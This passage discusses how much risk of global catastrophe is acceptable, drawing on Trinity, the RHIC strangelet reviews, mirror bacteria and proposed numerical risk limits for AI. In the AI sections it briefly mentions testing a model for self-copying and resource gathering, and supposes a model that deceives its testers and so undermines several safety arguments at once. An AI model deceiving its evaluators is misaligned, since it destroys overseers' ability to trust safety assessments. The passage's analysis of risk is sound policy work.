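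Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller worked out whether this could happen. The reaction would sustain itself only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, and they calculated that the losses would always exceed the gains. Kent (2003) writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they also considered reactions in clouds of steam from the oceans and thought these even less dangerous.

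Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, finds their case convincing, and we now know that they were right. But they admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction would spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They end their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Häggström concludes that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. He may be right, but the report is dated 1946, so its last sentence is poor evidence of how confident they were a year earlier.

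The report gives no probability of catastrophe. The well-known figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

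Compton lived for three years after the interview and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it. Kent infers that the interview reported him accurately, and that he believed a risk of about three in a million was the most he could accept for the war effort. In a world of about 2.4 billion people, that meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The figure is fair evidence of what one responsible person thought tolerable in wartime, though it is worthless as an estimate of the danger.

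### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before the collider started running, two readers of *Scientific American* asked whether it might be dangerous. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the collider might conceivably create "strangelets", lumps of an unknown form of matter, but that a disaster was not plausible. A British newspaper then ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and the laboratory's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

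An earlier review in California was less open. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes a committee that met privately in 1978 to consider whether another accelerator might create matter that would absorb its surroundings. After a day and a half, its members agreed that this would not happen. Their report was one page long, and few physicists saw it.

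Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible disasters. The first was a black hole, which a collision could not create because gravity between the particles would be far too weak. The second was that a violent collision could tip empty space, if it is only temporarily stable, into a new state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. The third was that the collider might make a strangelet.

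Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down, while a strangelet would also contain a third kind, strange. If it had a negative charge, it would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow. It might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The panel thought each of these conditions unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect that the lumps would be negatively charged or that the collider would produce them.

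### Evidence from cosmic rays and the Moon

The panel also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, and none has destroyed the vacuum. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its chance of destroying the vacuum is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

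For strangelets, the panel pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times with enough energy to be relevant, without destroying it. The comparison is inexact because any strangelet produced when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and probably break up. A strangelet produced by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest, which would give it a better chance of surviving.

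In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would gather in the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. From this limit, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk from RHIC was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

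Kent points out that this doesn't follow. If the yearly risk were exactly 2 × 10⁻⁹, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be 63%. Jaffe and colleagues note that the bound also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay before it reached a star yet live long enough to cause a catastrophe on Earth.

Kent found a more serious mistake in the first version of the Brookhaven panel's paper. The paper gave several bounds, based on more or less pessimistic assumptions, and described even a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". He suspects that the panel misread the evidence from the Moon. On the most pessimistic assumptions, if RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been practically zero (e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance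 of making one, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

### Was the risk acceptable?

With a world population of 6 billion, a 1 in 10,000 risk meant 600,000 expected deaths. The panel's revised calculations lowered its most pessimistic bound to 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. Even the bound that Dar and colleagues had called safe allowed for 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound was not reassuring enough by itself.

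Alvaro De Rújula, who had helped to calculate the bound, called multiplying it by the world's population "absurd". This was a weak reply, since regulators make the same calculation for ordinary hazards. A stronger reply would have been that the resulting figure of 120 was an upper limit, not an estimate. Kent stresses that the real risk could be zero, and that he is not judging the theoretical arguments, which most physicists found convincing.

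After Kent's criticism, the panel removed its reassuring remarks, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. This was a sound scientific correction. But Kent understands that the US government had approved the collider, RHIC, partly because of the first version of the panel's report, and he knows of no attempt to seek approval again. RHIC started in 2000 and caused no catastrophe.

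The federal judge Richard Posner tried to weigh the risk against the benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007) sets out Posner's inputs in *The Big One*. Posner doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for future people and valued each life at only $50,000, which made the destruction of the Earth a loss of $600 trillion. He chose a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, between the bounds of the two groups of physicists. Over ten years, with later years discounted at 3%, the expected loss came to about $500 million.

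Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year and its total cost at $1.7 billion. Without the risk, it was worth about $400 million more than it cost. With the risk, it was worth $100 million less. Small changes in the inputs reverse the result:

| Yearly probability | Value of a life | Expected loss | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Any | None | +$400 million |
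| 1 in 500 million | $50,000 | $10 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 500 million | $2 million | $400 million | About zero |
| 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $2 million | $20 billion | −$20 billion |

Posner used $2 million for less remote risks and argued that people care far less about a risk once it falls below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for this persuasive. The benefits were just as uncertain, and Posner suspected they might be close to zero. Parson concludes that such a calculation is more likely to justify a decision afterwards than to guide it, because the real disagreement is between people who value restraint and people who value bold discovery.

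Many physicists rejected the exercise altogether. In Hemel's *The End of the World As We Know It?*, the Harvard physicist Gary Feldman objects that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk isn't zero. This is a good objection if the theory is right, so its strength depends on how sure people can be of the theory.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a tiny calculated risk can be misleading. A scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

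P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The full probability is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

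One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, far more than the risk it was supposed to rule out. Experts make such errors even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the laboratory that had designed the Trinity bomb tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that it expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because the designers had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

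In the collider debate, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is biased evidence because only survivors can observe it. By then, RHIC had been running for five years. They used the ages of planets to calculate a new bound that avoided the bias, and Ord and colleagues accepted it as a correction. But *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the correction also contains a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, and intelligent life also appears at a constant rate, the date our planet formed can't be used to infer how common catastrophes are.

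Doubts about a report that puts a risk at one in a billion can raise the estimate far more than they can lower it, because it has almost no room to fall. If the report put the risk at 50%, doubts could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and one should trust the report, the best estimate would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

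The weak point is the estimate of the risk that remains if the argument fails. A flaw in a safety report leaves people with whatever they would have believed without the report, and doesn't add to the danger. Someone who already thought a disaster almost impossible could reasonably put that risk much lower than one in a thousand. This is surely right for dropping a pencil, which no one has reason to think dangerous, but less so for an experiment that could destroy the Earth by a known, if unlikely, mechanism.

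Several independent arguments are better than one, because if one fails, another may still hold. Before the Large Hadron Collider started near Geneva in 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They added that if the black holes didn't evaporate, they would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies and done no harm. If they could lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument can justify that much confidence, because the chance that someone has overlooked something is far greater.

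Ord and colleagues illustrate how demanding a limit can be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk of catastrophe if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that the risk was that low. They were right to ask for the reasons, even though many physicists would say it was obviously lower.

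It also matters who checks the argument. Posner worried that the Brookhaven panel's members wanted the experiments to go ahead, and proposed a federal board that could forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested that one team should assess the danger while a second did its best to prove that the experiment was unsafe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that the European laboratory CERN, where Dar and colleagues had done their analysis, could have gained from a delay at Brookhaven. This makes their support for RHIC somewhat more credible, although CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own.

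### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth nearly always uses the same form of each, with left-handed building blocks in its proteins and right-handed ones in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food outside the laboratory, it might kill people, animals and plants all over the world.

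In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. One of the scientists, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead, but didn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

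Nobody has built a mirror organism since. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years. Some researchers are now pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, and scientists have to decide how far this research can go before it brings them too close to making a complete organism.

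The physicists had better evidence of safety than the biologists do. Something like the collider experiments had already happened in nature, but there is no record of mirror bacteria ever existing. Biologists would also lose less by stopping, since they can study mirror molecules without building an organism, whereas Brookhaven had a finished machine ready to start.

Like mirror bacteria, AI has no natural precedent that people could check. But people have already spent heavily on it, as they had on the collider, and its promised benefits are far greater than those of either. The biologists' restraint is therefore encouraging, but only weak evidence that AI developers would do the same. Their agreement not to build mirror bacteria is also untested, because nobody can build them yet.

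### Numerical limits for AI

Häggström sees a similarity to Trinity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that further research was needed. The cases are similar, but Konopinski and his colleagues had a physical reason to think the disaster they studied was impossible, while OpenAI had only the results of tests on one model.

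Any risk limit for AI has to rely on the disputed expert estimates discussed earlier. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares these estimates with engineers' warnings about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite their objections. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support them, but the shuttle broke apart and its crew died. The disaster is a good reason to take rough estimates seriously, but it doesn't show how much risk to accept.

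Scott Aaronson's limit of 2%, his "Faust parameter", applies to AI development as a whole. He argues that many other things could wipe humanity out, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk. His argument depends on how large those other dangers are. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, as in the earlier example, it takes 20 years to add up to 2%. Accepting 2% could then be reasonable if AI removed most of the background risk for much longer than that. But one reader of the online essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* thinks the risk of literal extinction from other causes is vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. If so, Aaronson would need another reason to accept 2%.

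Häggström, who took seriously the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk, doesn't specify how much risk he would accept. He says only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%, and that developers should have to show before a release that the risk is small.

Kent derived a much stricter limit for colliders from British nuclear safety rules. These required operators handling nuclear waste to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident until it was below one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people, so the rules allowed about 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing this by a world population of 6 billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for the risk of a global catastrophe. With today's 8 billion, it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Kent also counted future generations, assuming that about 10¹⁷ people might live in the next billion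 years, which lowered the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

How strict a limit the nuclear rule would set for AI depends on which part of the rule is applied. If AI developers had to meet the same probability as a waste site, one in a million a year, the rule would allow 8,000 expected deaths from AI every year. A limit based on the same expected number of deaths would be more than a billion times stricter. This stricter limit is closer to the rule's purpose, since regulators accept one in a million only because so few people would die.

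Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if its chance of causing extinction is lower than an asteroid's, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an existing danger does not justify adding another, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that everybody dies eventually.

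*On extinction risk over time and AI* goes further and argues for an acceptable extinction risk of zero, because people who accept one risk of extinction will find reasons to accept the next. It makes exceptions if AI would lower the total risk of extinction, or if the alternative would be worse than extinction. The first exception is broad enough to cover Aaronson's case for a 2% limit.

The table compares these limits, with expected deaths worked out for 8 billion people:

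| Limit | Expected deaths | Benefits | Baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson: 2% in total | 160 million | Protection from other dangers | A future already at risk | Each person, by their own judgment |
| Compton: 3 in a million for one test | 24,000 | Help in winning a war | A world war | Project leaders, in secret |
| Häggström's example: 1 in a million for one model | 8,000 | A useful product | The model stays unreleased | Well-informed voters |
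| Asteroid test: 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year | Not weighed | Natural extinction risk | Laboratories and their advisers |
| Nuclear-waste rule, scaled to 8 billion people: 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year | 0.000005 a year | Not weighed | No added risk | Regulators, in advance |
| *On extinction risk over time and AI*: zero, with two exceptions | None | Never enough by themselves | Other extinction risks and worse fates | Not stated |

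The strictest limits leave out benefits, which makes more sense for nuclear waste than for a technology that might save lives. Worldwide, about 8,000 people, or one in a million, die every 70 minutes. If a safe AI could prevent most deaths from disease, a person-affecting view would justify a risk well above one in a million to get it even a day sooner. The limits that Jones and Bostrom derive from their models are much higher for this reason. On an impersonal view, the future lives that extinction would prevent could outweigh the deaths from a day's delay many times over.

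A very strict limit might also be impossible to meet. Suppose a developer argues that a system is almost certainly harmless, but the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the argument is wrong. Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, a 1% chance of error leaves a total risk of at least 1 in 2,000. To get the total below one in a million, the chance of error would have to be under 1 in 50,000. To meet the scaled nuclear rule, it would have to be under about 1 in 80 trillion, which no argument about AI could achieve. Supporting that rule is in effect supporting a ban, at least until the risk no longer depends on a complicated argument.

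Three arguments, each with a 1% chance of error, would bring the risk down to 1 in 20 million if they were independent. Arguments about the same AI system rarely are. A model that deceived its testers, for example, could undermine all three at once.

### What would people accept?

Surveys about extinction usually measure how likely people think it is or how bad they think it would be, and neither shows the largest risk they would accept. A person can think extinction unlikely and still refuse to risk it, or think it would be terrible and still accept a small chance of it to get a cure.

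Kent wanted to know how people today would judge a three-in-a-million risk of global catastrophe. Readers of the 1959 interview with Compton don't seem to have minded, since Kent found no sign of a controversy. But they had already survived the test and were reading about a war their side had won. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths for the sake of RHIC. He also found that thoughtful people disagreed completely about the asteroid test.

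A survey would have to be worded carefully, because the same risk can sound negligible as "three in a million" and horrifying as "24,000 expected deaths." People would also need to know what they would gain, what would happen without the technology, and whether they would face the risk once or every year.

Experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. Compton, Aaronson and the Brookhaven panel were all experts in their fields, yet the risks they thought tolerable ranged from three in a million to 2%. Posner insisted that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists". Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

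Kent recommended that society agree on limits well before any dangerous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the outcome take part in the debate. At Brookhaven the argument began only when the collider was almost ready to start. By then, a strict limit would have left an expensive new machine idle.
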